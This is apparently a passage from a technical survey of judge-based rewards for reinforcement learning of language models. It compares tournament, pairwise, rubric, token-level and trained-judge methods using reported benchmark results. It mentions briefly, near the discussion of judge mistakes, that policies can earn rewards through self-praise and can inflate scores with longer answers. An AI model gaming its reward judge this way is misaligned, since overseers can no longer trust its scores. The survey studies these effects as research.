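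Pointwise GRPO made no progress on travel planning, but this isn't strong evidence for tournaments because the comparison with ArenaRL was unfair. Zhang and colleagues had the pointwise judge evaluate only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also evaluated the path. The judges in the final test scored both, so the pointwise baseline, unlike ArenaRL, was trained on only part of what the test measured.

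In the research results, many policies failed to produce a valid answer because their searches filled the available context. The ArenaRL judging prompt rewards searches without redundancy, so the policy may have learned to finish before its context filled up. A judge that sees only the answer can't reward efficient searching directly. The win rates leave out failed attempts, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on only 17 of the 100 requests.

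ArenaRL also leads on the four research criteria that concern the answer rather than the path, winning about 58% of comparisons on average, against 21% for GRPO. This makes it less likely that the test simply rewarded better-looking tool calls, although better research also leads to better answers. A baseline using a pointwise judge that read whole trajectories would have shown how much of the gain came from comparing them.

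Qwen3-Max was also both the training judge and one of the two test judges. The test verdicts agreed with people's verdicts 73.9% of the time, which suggests that the policy learned more than the quirks of Qwen3-Max's judgments. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B without any example trajectories. Its win rate on requests for nearby places rose from 0 to 71%, so the rankings gave a usable signal even when most of the early answers were bad.

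### Repeated tournaments: Tournament-GRPO

One bad verdict can distort the result of a single knockout tournament. Tournament-GRPO, published by Yang and colleagues in May 2026, runs several tournaments for each group of answers and adds up the results. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports using web search, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven criteria for each request in advance.

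In the simplest version, a tournament for eight rollouts works as follows:

1. The program shuffles the rollouts and forms four pairs.
2. The judge reads each pair once, with the rubric, and picks a winner.
3. Each winner gets one point and moves on to the next round.
4. After three rounds and seven calls, the champion has three points, the losing finalist two, the semi-final losers one each and the other four none.

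The program repeats this with new random pairings and adds up the points. It then rescales the totals so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds a separate point for the correct format. It doesn't seed the answers or call the judge again with the order swapped. Repetition and shuffling are supposed to even out bad luck and position bias.

With a single tournament of eight correctly formatted answers, the champion gets an advantage of 2.02, the runner-up 1.07, each semi-final loser 0.12 and each of the four first-round losers −0.83. This concentrates the reward on the winner more than ArenaRL's even spacing does, and it doesn't distinguish between the first-round losers.

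A second version puts rollouts in groups of four, and the judge picks two winners from each group. The tournament ends when two rollouts remain, after three calls to the judge.

An example in the paper shows how inconsistent the judge's verdicts can be. Across two tournaments for a request to write a research methodology, the highest total in the group was three points. Winning one tournament earns three points, so each champion must have lost in the first round of the other tournament. If the verdicts had followed a consistent ranking, the best rollout would have won both tournaments and scored six. Rescaling turns the best total into 1 in either case, so the reward doesn't reflect how much the two tournaments' results differed.

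#### The scores and the effect of repetition

Yang and colleagues tested the policies on Deep Research Bench after 600 and 1,100 training steps. The table shows the results for both versions with different numbers of tournaments.

| Tournaments per group | Pairs, step 600 | Pairs, step 1,100 | Fours, step 600 | Fours, step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
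| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The untrained policy scored 32.13. At step 1,100, comparing all pairs gave 50.57, and the best pointwise baseline, GDPO, gave 50.71. GDPO scores each criterion separately and normalises the scores before combining them. The best tournament setting reached 55.09, which is 4.38 points above GDPO, the strongest baseline. The 4.52-point lead in the abstract is over all-pairs judging.

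Scores rise and fall as the number of tournaments increases, although more tournaments should make the ranking more reliable and so raise scores steadily until they level off. For the version with pairs, going from two tournaments to three lowered the score by 5 points at step 1,100, and going from three to four raised it by 7. Yang and colleagues suggest that different settings suit different stages of training. A simpler explanation is that scores vary by several points between training runs. Each result comes from a single run, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

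This also affects the headline comparison, which sets the best of ten tournament settings against a single run of all-pairs judging. The ten settings average 51.8 at step 1,100, about one point above the two strongest baselines. The best setting also did not save judging work. Its eight tournaments took 24 calls per group with four reports in each, so the judge did 96 report readings. Comparing all pairs takes 28 calls but only 56 readings.

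The same Qwen2.5-72B model supplied the training rewards and graded these tests, so Yang and colleagues had a different Qwen model regrade some of the policies from step 600. The four tournament-trained policies scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all-pairs judging and 33.5 for the best pointwise baseline. The tournaments' advantage therefore wasn't limited to the training judge's grades. However, one of the four had scored below all-pairs judging under the training judge, so the order of the methods depends partly on which model grades.

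On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, the differences were smaller. Tournament policies scored 51.1 to 52.5, the all-pairs policy scored 51.7, and the best pointwise baseline scored 50.6.

### Comparisons with the same policy and judge

Two later papers, *RankBuffer* and the MatrixReward paper, each compared both tournament methods with pointwise scoring and all-pairs judging under shared conditions. Both papers trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary chat requests without tools, so every method judged only the answers. This removes the main problem with ArenaRL's own comparison. The table shows averages over four benchmarks. Its two columns aren't comparable because the papers used different training data and judges.

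| Reward | *RankBuffer* | MatrixReward paper |
|---|---|---|
| Best pointwise baseline | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 56.8 | 57.8 |
| ArenaRL | 57.5 | 58.6 |
| All pairs, converted to ranks | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| All pairs, number of wins | 57.7 | 61.8 |

Comparing answers worked better than scoring them one at a time in both papers, but the advantage was much smaller than in ArenaRL's travel experiment. Pointwise training also worked reasonably well. In *RankBuffer*, it raised the policy's average score by 18 points from 35.0, while ArenaRL raised it by 22.

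The two papers report different results on whether a tournament can replace a full set of comparisons. In *RankBuffer*, ArenaRL scored within 0.2 points of the better of two all-pairs methods and beat the other. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, it trailed both by about 3 points. Both papers graded the benchmarks with the same judge they used for training, and both proposed a method of their own. Some of the MatrixReward researchers had also worked on Tournament-GRPO, so they had no obvious reason to make that method look bad.

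*RankBuffer*'s own method makes fewer judge calls by reusing old answers. For each request, it keeps a short, ranked list of earlier answers. The judge reads the list and one new rollout, then places the rollout in the ranking. Only rollouts placed at the same point need a further comparison. This took about 9 calls per group of eight rollouts, against 25 for ArenaRL, and the policy's average score was 57.3, almost the same as ArenaRL's.

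### What a ranking discards

Like win rates, ranks don't show how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one of eight travel plans works and the other seven miss the last train home. The best of those seven ranks second and gets an advantage of 1.09, so training makes that plan more likely even though it misses the train. With accurate pointwise scores, the working plan would get an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven about −0.4 each.

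The scores from ArenaRL's judge could distinguish these cases, but the reward depends only on the final order. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward should have "margin awareness", meaning that the difference between two rewards should be proportional to the difference in quality, but evenly spaced ranks can't reflect the size of that difference.

In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep more of this information. They train models on mathematics and programming, and use a judge only when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. The judge compares each new solution with the best, median and worst of those that have already arrived. For eight solutions, that means at most 18 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The program then fits Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts. Solutions face different opponents, and these scores, unlike plain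 win rates, account for how strong those opponents are. A penalty on large scores keeps the score of an undefeated solution finite.

The fitted scores can be unevenly spaced, so two similar solutions can get similar rewards. But Zhou and colleagues then rescale each group's scores to run from 0 to 1, similar to how Tournament-GRPO rescales its points, so a group with tiny differences gets the same range as one with huge differences.

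A ranking also doesn't show whether the whole group is bad. The best of eight useless answers gets the same 1.53 as the best of eight excellent ones. Pointwise scores don't fully solve this, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes any quality that all the rollouts share. They help only when the judge gives every bad answer the same score, so that none is rewarded, which can't happen in a ranking without ties.

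The reverse problem occurs in strong groups, where half the rollouts get a negative advantage even if all of them are good. On tasks where a program can check the answer, Niu and colleagues address this by setting a lower limit on the advantage of a correct answer and an upper limit on that of an incorrect one. A program can't check a short story this way, but it could check parts of a travel plan, such as whether the total cost is within the budget.

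Comparing rollouts with fixed reference answers can also show whether a whole group is bad. If all eight rollouts lose to every reference answer, they tie and the policy learns nothing from them. Wang and colleagues tried this kind of comparison with reference answers from a fixed model. With their larger judge and one vote per comparison, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 39.4%, compared with 38.7% when the rollouts competed with each other.

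In *RankBuffer*, the same idea did much worse, averaging 51.6 against 57.7 for comparisons within the group. The seven reference answers there came from an existing dataset, and the policy's own answers may have become better than those during training.

*RankBuffer*'s own list avoids this by adding new answers as the policy improves. After the first pass through the data, 71% of the answers in the top tenth of the quality scale were rollouts that had beaten everything on the list when they joined it. By the end of training, 82% were. The list could also show that a whole group is worse than earlier answers, but the program converts each rollout's position into a rank within its group, so the reward doesn't reflect this.

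## Scoring criterion by criterion: a 2026 experiment on rubric judges

A win rate or a rank only compares an answer with others in its group. The main alternative is to score each answer against a rubric, a fixed list of requirements for that request, so that the score doesn't depend on the other rollouts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained policies this way on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that scores answers one at a time.

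### A weighted checklist

A language model first reads the question and a reference answer and writes the rubric, which has 7.5 criteria on average. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues give these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

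r = Σ w(j) c(j) / Σ w(j)

Here w(j) is the weight of criterion j, and c(j) is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit doctors use for dissolved salts), but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers. Answer X calculates the 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer Y recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

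| Criterion | Weight | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |

X earns 1.7 / 4.3, or 0.40, and Y earns 2.6 / 4.3, or 0.60. The order is right, but X still gets two-thirds of Y's reward even though its recommendation is dangerous. According to the instructions for writing medical rubrics, an answer that lacks an essential item is invalid, but under this scoring it only loses that item's weight.

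### The case for rubrics

One argument for rubrics is that they need fewer judge calls than pairwise comparison, but this depends on how the rubric is used. Checking each criterion in its own call takes about 120 calls for a group of 16 rollouts, as many as comparing every pair once. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This method takes one call per rollout, or 16 for the group, and produced the better policy overall.

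People can also inspect a rubric and correct a bad criterion before training starts. They can see why an answer scored badly from the list of criteria it failed. The one-call version doesn't provide this list, because the judge returns only a total.

The third argument is that the score means something outside the group. A reward of 0.6 means the answer met 60% of the weighted requirements, whatever the other rollouts scored. If the average rises from 0.4 to 0.7 during training, the policy has improved by the judge's standard, whereas the average win rate within the group would stay at 1/2. GRPO discards this information, but a training team can still use it to follow progress or to skip requests the policy has mastered. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that one can always derive a preference between two answers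 from verdicts on criteria, but can't tell from a preference alone which criteria each answer met.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes a statistical argument for scoring each criterion separately. Eight equally weighted yes/no criteria allow nine levels of reward instead of two. If the judge's errors on the eight criteria are independent, the noise in the total is also about a third as large as the noise in one criterion. But independence is doubtful, because a judge that favors a confident tone may wrongly pass the same answer on several criteria.

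Gunjal and colleagues' results support rubrics over plain scores. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter policy did on 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark after training with different rewards. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave a score from 1 to 10 in every case.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the request | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
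| A rubric from a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric from people | 34.8% |
| A rubric from a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric added 12 points, but showing the judge a reference answer added almost 8. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it favours policies trained on rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain over plain scores was at most 7%. In another test, removing the category labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the weights seem to matter little.

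None of these experiments included a pairwise judge. Huang and colleagues did compare pointwise scoring with a rubric to pairwise judging against a reference answer, and found that the two methods trained equally good policies.

Rubric scores lose their value when the judge is too generous. *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, first used a judge that marked each criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied. About half of the total scores came out close to the maximum, so they barely separated good reports from poor ones. In the next version, the judge compared each report with one from a stronger model. The agent's early reports nearly always lost, so the comparisons also gave almost no training signal.

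### Testing the details of a rubric judge

In September 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested how the judge's instructions affect the policy in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Their team, at ShanghaiTech University, is different from the ArenaRL team. Their judges also score answers one at a time.

They trained two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using either a 3-billion-parameter judge, Qwen2.5-3B, or a 20-billion-parameter one, gpt-oss-20b. They trained each policy with each judge separately on the medical and scientific questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, then tested it on two benchmarks from the same field. This gives 16 settings, each with one policy, one judge and one benchmark. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the policies' answers.

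In the standard procedure, the judge reads one answer and one criterion, writes a critique and then gives a verdict of true or false. The reward is a weighted sum like the one above, except that a criterion can describe a fault and carry a negative weight. The researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time.

They also measured the *tie rate*, the share of answer pairs in a group that have exactly the same reward, averaged over all groups. In the paper's example, six of eight answers have a reward of 0.8, one has 0.6 and one has 0. The eight answers form 28 pairs, and in 15 of these both answers have 0.8, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%.

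GRPO would give the six tied answers an advantage of 0.47 each, the answer with a reward of 0.6 an advantage of −0.28, and the answer with a reward of 0 an advantage of −2.56. The policy would mainly learn to avoid answers like the last one, and would learn nothing about which of the six is best. With the standard procedure, 26% to 38% of pairs had equal rewards, and all eight answers tied in 3% to 8% of groups.

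The next table shows how often each change gave a better policy than the standard procedure. A difference counts as clear if it exceeds the sum of the standard deviations of the two sets of repeated runs.

| Change | Better policy | Clearly better | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true/false | 10 of 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Verdict before critique | 12 of 16 | 5 | 1 |
| All criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | 0 | 6 |

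By this measure, 31 of the 48 differences are unclear. The settings aren't independent, because each trained policy supplies two of them. All three comparisons share the same standard runs, so one unlucky set of those runs would make several changes look good at once. This may have happened on the science questions with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and the smaller judge, where using ratings, putting the verdict first and leaving out the critique all raised scores, by 2.7 to 4.4 points out of 100.

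#### Ratings or true/false

Ratings did better in seven of eight settings with the 20-billion-parameter judge, but in only three of eight with the smaller one. If the two formats were equally good and the settings independent, ratings would do better in at least 10 of the 16 settings about 23% of the time, so the evidence for a general advantage is weak. The evidence is stronger for the larger judge, although the average gain was only about 1 point out of 100.

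Ratings lowered the tie rate for every combination of policy, judge and field, as expected from a finer scale. A judge using ratings can give a 5 to an answer that half meets a criterion, while a true/false judge has to mark the criterion as either met or unmet. A weak judge may be unable to distinguish a 5 from a 7, and then the extra levels mostly add noise.

#### Verdict first or critique first

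Zhang and colleagues compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, a critique after the verdict, or only a verdict. Writing the critique after the verdict produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, counting two ties for best. It was best or tied for best in all eight settings with the 3-billion-parameter judge.

This goes against the reasoning behind the MT-Bench prompt, which has the judge explain itself first to improve its verdict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. If so, leaving out the critique should help too. But with the smaller judge, verdict alone beat critique-first in four settings, lost in three and tied in one.

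The winning order is also hard to explain, because a critique written after the verdict can't change that verdict. The smaller judge also gives its verdict immediately when it writes no critique, so the two setups differ only in the wording of the prompt. Yet adding a critique after the verdict produced better policies than the verdict alone in seven of those eight settings and tied in the other. Either the request for a critique changes the judge's verdicts, or much of the difference is luck.

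#### One criterion per call or all at once

Judging all the criteria in one call reduces the number of calls per group of eight from about 60 to 8. It gave a better policy than judging each criterion separately in only 6 of 16 settings, and all six clear differences favored separate judging.

Scoring the whole rubric at once mainly hurt the smaller judge. It marked more criteria as true, especially those early or in the middle of the list. On the science questions, its tie rate rose from 33% to 57% for one policy and from 26% to 64% for the other. In the second case, all eight rewards were equal in a third of the groups, so those groups gave the policy no training signal. With the larger judge, the policies lost only about 0.4 points on average, which many teams would accept for a sevenfold reduction in calls.

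Zhang and colleagues repeated the three tests with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size. Ratings scored higher on three of four benchmarks, giving the verdict before the critique scored higher on three, and judging everything in one call scored higher on two. These results add little evidence because they compare the best scores from any point in training, without repeated runs.

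### Why accurate verdicts can train a worse policy

To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues saved answers from training and compared each judge's verdicts on them with those of three stronger models. Ratings made the larger judge less accurate than true/false verdicts did in all four combinations of policy and field, but usually trained a better policy. They made the smaller judge more accurate in three of the four combinations, but usually trained a worse policy. Part of this mismatch may arise because the two kinds of accuracy aren't fully comparable. A rating that is one point off counts as 90% right, while a true/false verdict is either right or wrong.

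Another reason is that GRPO learns only from differences within a group, while accuracy also counts verdicts that are the same for every answer. Suppose eight answers all meet nine of ten equally weighted criteria, and four of them also meet the tenth. A lenient judge that marks every criterion as met is right in 76 of 80 verdicts, or 95%, but it gives all eight answers a reward of 1, so the policy learns nothing from them. A strict judge that wrongly fails every answer on two of the nine shared criteria but judges the tenth correctly is right only 80% of the time. It gives the four better answers 0.8 and the others 0.7, the same gap that correct verdicts would produce, so GRPO gets the right training signal.

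Xie and colleagues found something similar when they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions. Each of their judges combines a frozen language model with a small classifier. The model processes the question, an answer and one criterion. Without the model writing a verdict, the classifier uses its internal activations to predict whether GPT-4o would judge that the answer meets the criterion. The best judge was smaller than the policy, and all the judges scored answers one at a time, not in pairs. Agreement with GPT-4o is on a scale from 0 to 1.

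| Size of the judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 64.3 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 58.8 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 50.6 |

The policy scored 23.2 before training. The larger judges agreed slightly more with GPT-4o on stored answers, but during training they scored more of the policy's answers near the limit of the scale, which left less variation in rewards within each group. In a blind test, members of the research team preferred the best policy's answer to the untrained model's on 72 of 100 questions, so the gain was not only a result of how GPT-4o grades.

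Ties can't fully explain the results, however. With the smaller judge, critique-first always had the lowest tie rate of the three orders but never produced the best policy. When the larger judge scored the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's answers to medical questions without writing critiques, 69% of pairs had equal rewards and 39% of groups had all rewards equal, compared with 35% and 6% under the standard procedure. The resulting policies still scored almost the same on both medical benchmarks (26.2 against 26.1, and 32.3 against 32.1). Zhang and colleagues recorded tie rates only over the first 80 steps of one run, so the rates may not describe the rest of training.

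The kind of mistakes a judge makes also matters. In Writing-Zero, the less accurate judge gave the policy less opportunity to earn rewards through self-praise.

The judges' scores were more clearly useful for choosing among answers than for training. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues had a policy write up to 40 answers per question and a judge pick the best one using the rubric. With 40 answers, the chosen answer scored 17.2 points higher on average than a single attempt. Scoring 40 answers takes 40 judge calls, while comparing every pair would take 780. The final grader used the same rubric as the judge, so the gain shows how well the judge applied the rubric, not whether people would prefer its choice.

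### Combining comparisons with criteria

Shen and colleagues combine the two approaches by calculating a separate win rate for each criterion. Their program gives a criterion more weight if its win rates vary widely within the group and it doesn't duplicate another criterion, then mixes this weight with the one in the rubric. Next, it creates two imaginary answers, one with the group's best result on every criterion and one with the worst. A rollout's reward is its distance from the worst answer, divided by the sum of its distances from both.

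This calculation mattered as much as the comparisons. With it, the policy averaged 63.0 over four benchmarks. With a plain weighted average of the same win rates, the policy scored 59.8, which is lower than the 61.8 it scored when training counted wins in overall verdicts, without separate criteria. Even with all the criteria for a pair in one call, training with comparisons used 0.52 billion judge tokens, against 0.07 billion for the best pointwise baseline.

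#### Finding new criteria by comparing answers

A rubric written before training can't cover everything the policy will start doing. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. Both get full marks, although comparing them would show the difference.

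Their method uses comparisons to extend the rubric during training:

1. For each request, the current policy writes eight answers, and an earlier version of it writes eight more.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads these in pairs, one from each model, together with the existing rubric. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with weights.
3. Another step removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
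4. GPT-4.1-mini scores each rollout separately against the old and new criteria, and GRPO uses the weighted sum.

The comparisons determine only what the pointwise judge checks, not which answer wins. Sun and colleagues' learned list has a similar role, but these comparisons use fresh answers from the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, starting from human-written rubrics. The table shows its win rates in percent. The middle column corrects for the AlpacaEval judge's bias toward longer answers.

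| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human criteria | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human criteria plus new ones from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human criteria plus new ones from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria from pairs gave the best result in every column. But the 25-point gain on AlpacaEval shrinks to about 2 points after the length correction, so most of it probably came from longer answers. A checklist that rewards an answer for mentioning things tends to favor longer answers during training.

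The advantage of pairs over single answers is also uncertain. The single-answer version took its criteria only from the original model's answers, so those criteria weren't based on any new behavior the policy developed during training. Testing a version that takes criteria from single answers by the current policy would show whether the comparison itself helps.

#### Dividing a verdict among the words

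Most of the rewards described so far give every part of an answer the same credit. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the ShanghaiTech group, divides the reward among the answer's tokens. Its judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so it is no larger than the policy, and it scores each answer on its own with true/false verdicts.

After each verdict of true, the program calculates how sensitive the probability of that verdict is to each token. Inside the model, a token is a list of numbers, e(t). The program finds the gradient g(t), which describes how small changes to those numbers would change the logarithm of the verdict's probability. The product of the two estimates how much the token contributed:

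b(t) = g(t) · e(t)

A softmax function turns these contributions into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the criterion's weight. All this takes one backward pass through the judge, the same kind of calculation that training uses.

Suppose an answer has four tokens and a reward of 0.5, which is split among them in shares of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The tokens receive 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. A token's advantage depends on the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer, and these sums are 0.50, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05. The program compares each sum with those of all other tokens in the group, so the second token gets much more credit than the third.

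A verdict of false contributes nothing, so the method can't locate where an answer fell short unless the rubric lists that fault as a criterion with a negative weight.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the HealthBench score rose from 32.2 to 39.5 with ordinary GRPO and to 44.5 with token rewards. Token rewards beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.8 points on the other three benchmarks. On the two medical benchmarks, they reached GRPO's level in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps. A grader from another model family also rated token rewards above GRPO on all four benchmarks. Replacing the judge with a 30-billion-parameter model raised the HealthBench score only to 45.9.

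The method of measuring contributions affects the results. Two simpler versions that used only the size of the gradient scored 38.7 and 38.0 on HealthBench, slightly below ordinary GRPO. The paper reports that both beat GRPO, but the GRPO row in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores.

The method needs access to the judge's weights, which rules out most commercial models. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on verdicts about single answers, but a program could calculate the same gradients for a pairwise judge's probability of choosing answer A, and so estimate which passages raised or lowered that probability.

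## Training the judge on the answers it will grade: RLLM and an Indic language model

Most of the judges described so far are ready-made language models with a prompt. A judge can also be trained with reinforcement learning, as Writing-Zero's was, by rewarding it for each correct verdict. This requires answers of known quality. Researchers at Meta report that the best source of these answers is the policy itself.

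### Pairs with a known winner: J1

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 pairs of answers without human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the losing answer is one that reaches a wrong result. The other 17,000 pairs use requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model altered each request, and its answer to the altered version became the losing answer. If a user wanted a packing list for a week in Norway, the losing answer might be a good list for a weekend.

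The judge, a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters, reads the request and both answers, reasons in writing and names the better answer. It earns a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The reward does not depend on the reasoning, but the trained judges listed criteria, wrote their own reference answers and rechecked their conclusions. The length of their reasoning settled at about 500 tokens.

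To reduce position bias, each pair appears in both orders in the same training batch. A stricter version rewards the judge only if it is right in both orders. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter judge was right in both orders on 32.3% of JudgeBench pairs. This rose to 42.0% after training with the standard reward and 45.4% with the stricter one.

Whitehouse and colleagues also used the pairs to train a pointwise judge, which earns a reward of 1 if it gives the better answer the higher score. It got 57.7% of the JudgeBench pairs right, much more than the pairwise judge, but the pairwise judge had to be right in both orders of each pair and the pointwise judge only once. On a larger benchmark of 12,700 pairs, the pairwise judge's accuracy averaged 58.8% over the two orders, and the pointwise judge's was 58.5%, counting ties as half right. The two 70-billion-parameter judges were also within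 a point of each other by this measure.

The 70-billion-parameter judge still trailed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model nearly ten times its size, on every benchmark except RewardBench. The researchers had used RewardBench to choose which version of their judge to report.

They did not train a policy with these judges. The WildChat pairs also differ from those a judge compares during policy training, because two rollouts from the same policy both respond to the actual request.

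### Practising on the policy's answers: RLLM

A later Meta project replaced the artificial pairs with answers from the policy. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) describe it in the second part of *Reasoning over mathematical objects* and call it RLLM, reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. It works as follows:

1. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, writes 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems.
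2. A stronger teacher, gpt-oss-120b, labels each answer right or wrong.
3. The program selects a balanced set of right and wrong answers, 18,774 in total.
4. The judge, Qwen3-32B, reasons about each answer and scores it. It earns 1 if it agrees with the teacher and 0 if not.
5. The trained judge supplies the rewards while the policy trains with GRPO on 3,000 problems.

These experiments are a comparison case, because the judge scores answers one at a time and the tasks have correct solutions. The judge doesn't see those solutions, which are often formulas or matrices that are hard for a simple program to compare. The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions after training with different judges.

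| Source of the reward | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Best of three scalar reward models (7 billion) | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4 |

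"Untrained" here means the model had no special training as a judge. The best judge beat the best scalar reward model by 7.3 points. Its size doesn't fully explain the gap, since even the 1.7-billion-parameter judge did better than the scalar models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The two judges trained on another model's answers became more accurate on new answers from that model, but they trained slightly worse policies than the untrained judge did. They may have learned to spot mistakes that the policy doesn't make.

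The evidence for training the judge on the policy's own answers is weaker than the table suggests, because one competition, HMMT 2024, strongly affects the averages. Without it, the best judge's lead over the untrained one falls from 1.5 points to 0.3, and its lead over the judges trained on other models' answers falls from 2.3–3.0 points to 1.3. The results are therefore slightly better evidence that training on other models' answers does harm than that training on the policy's own answers helps. In a second experiment, where the judge could see the correct solution, training the judge raised the policy's score from 41.2 to 43.2.

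RLLM also collects the practice answers only once, before the policy starts training. The policy then changes for up to 1,000 steps while the judge stays the same, so the judge increasingly grades answers unlike those it learned from. Collecting fresh answers and labels during training would prevent this but take more resources.

### One answer, two or three at a time

Aggarwal and colleagues switched to pairwise judging for requests without a correct answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 WildChat requests and used a copy of the original model, with no further training, as the judge. They expect that training the judge on the policy's answers would help here too, but leave testing this to future work.

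The judge gave each answer it read a score from 0 to 10, and an answer's reward was its average score. The researchers compared four formats. The single-pivot format uses one random rollout as the reference, as Writing-Zero does, but keeps the scores instead of reducing them to a win or a loss. The judge read every pair in both orders. The results are win rates in percent, and those in the AlpacaEval column are corrected for length.

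| Format | Judged per group of eight | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 8 answers | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Single pivot | 7 pairs | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 28 pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Three-way | 56 triples | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs gave better results than pointwise scoring in every column. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded the benchmarks, so unlike in several earlier experiments, the gain can't come from training the policy to match the final grader's preferences. Comparing against a single pivot takes a quarter as many calls as comparing all pairs, but on AlpacaEval it produced less than a quarter of the gain that all pairs achieved over pointwise scoring.

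More comparisons helped most on the hard prompts, where the margins of error are about 0.8 points and three-way judging scored highest. On creative writing the margins are about 1.5 points, so the order of the four formats could be due to chance. The evidence against scalar reward models is also weaker for writing than for mathematics. A policy trained with Athene, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, scored 15.8 on creative writing, slightly above the all-pairs result, but only 4.3 on the hard prompts.

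### How much stronger the judge must be

Aggarwal and colleagues' results support the claim that a large gap in ability between judge and policy helps, but not their stronger claim that it is essential. An untrained judge of the policy's own size raised the mathematics score by 3.6 points, more than half of the 6.7 points gained with the untrained 32-billion-parameter judge. Using gpt-oss-120b as the judge brought no further gain, though that model uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token.

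A judge's parameter count is a poor guide to how much it will improve the policy. Llama-3.1-8B is almost five times as large as the policy, yet the policy hardly improved with it as the judge, probably because Llama is worse at math than the policy. Xie and colleagues trained their best policy with a judge smaller than the policy.

To be useful, a judge must prefer the better of two answers more often than not, and its mistakes must not all favour the same feature. It doesn't need to write better answers than the policy. But an equally able judge makes the same mistakes as the policy. If both models have learned the same false historical date, the judge won't penalise an answer for containing it. A stronger judge is more likely to have learned the right date.

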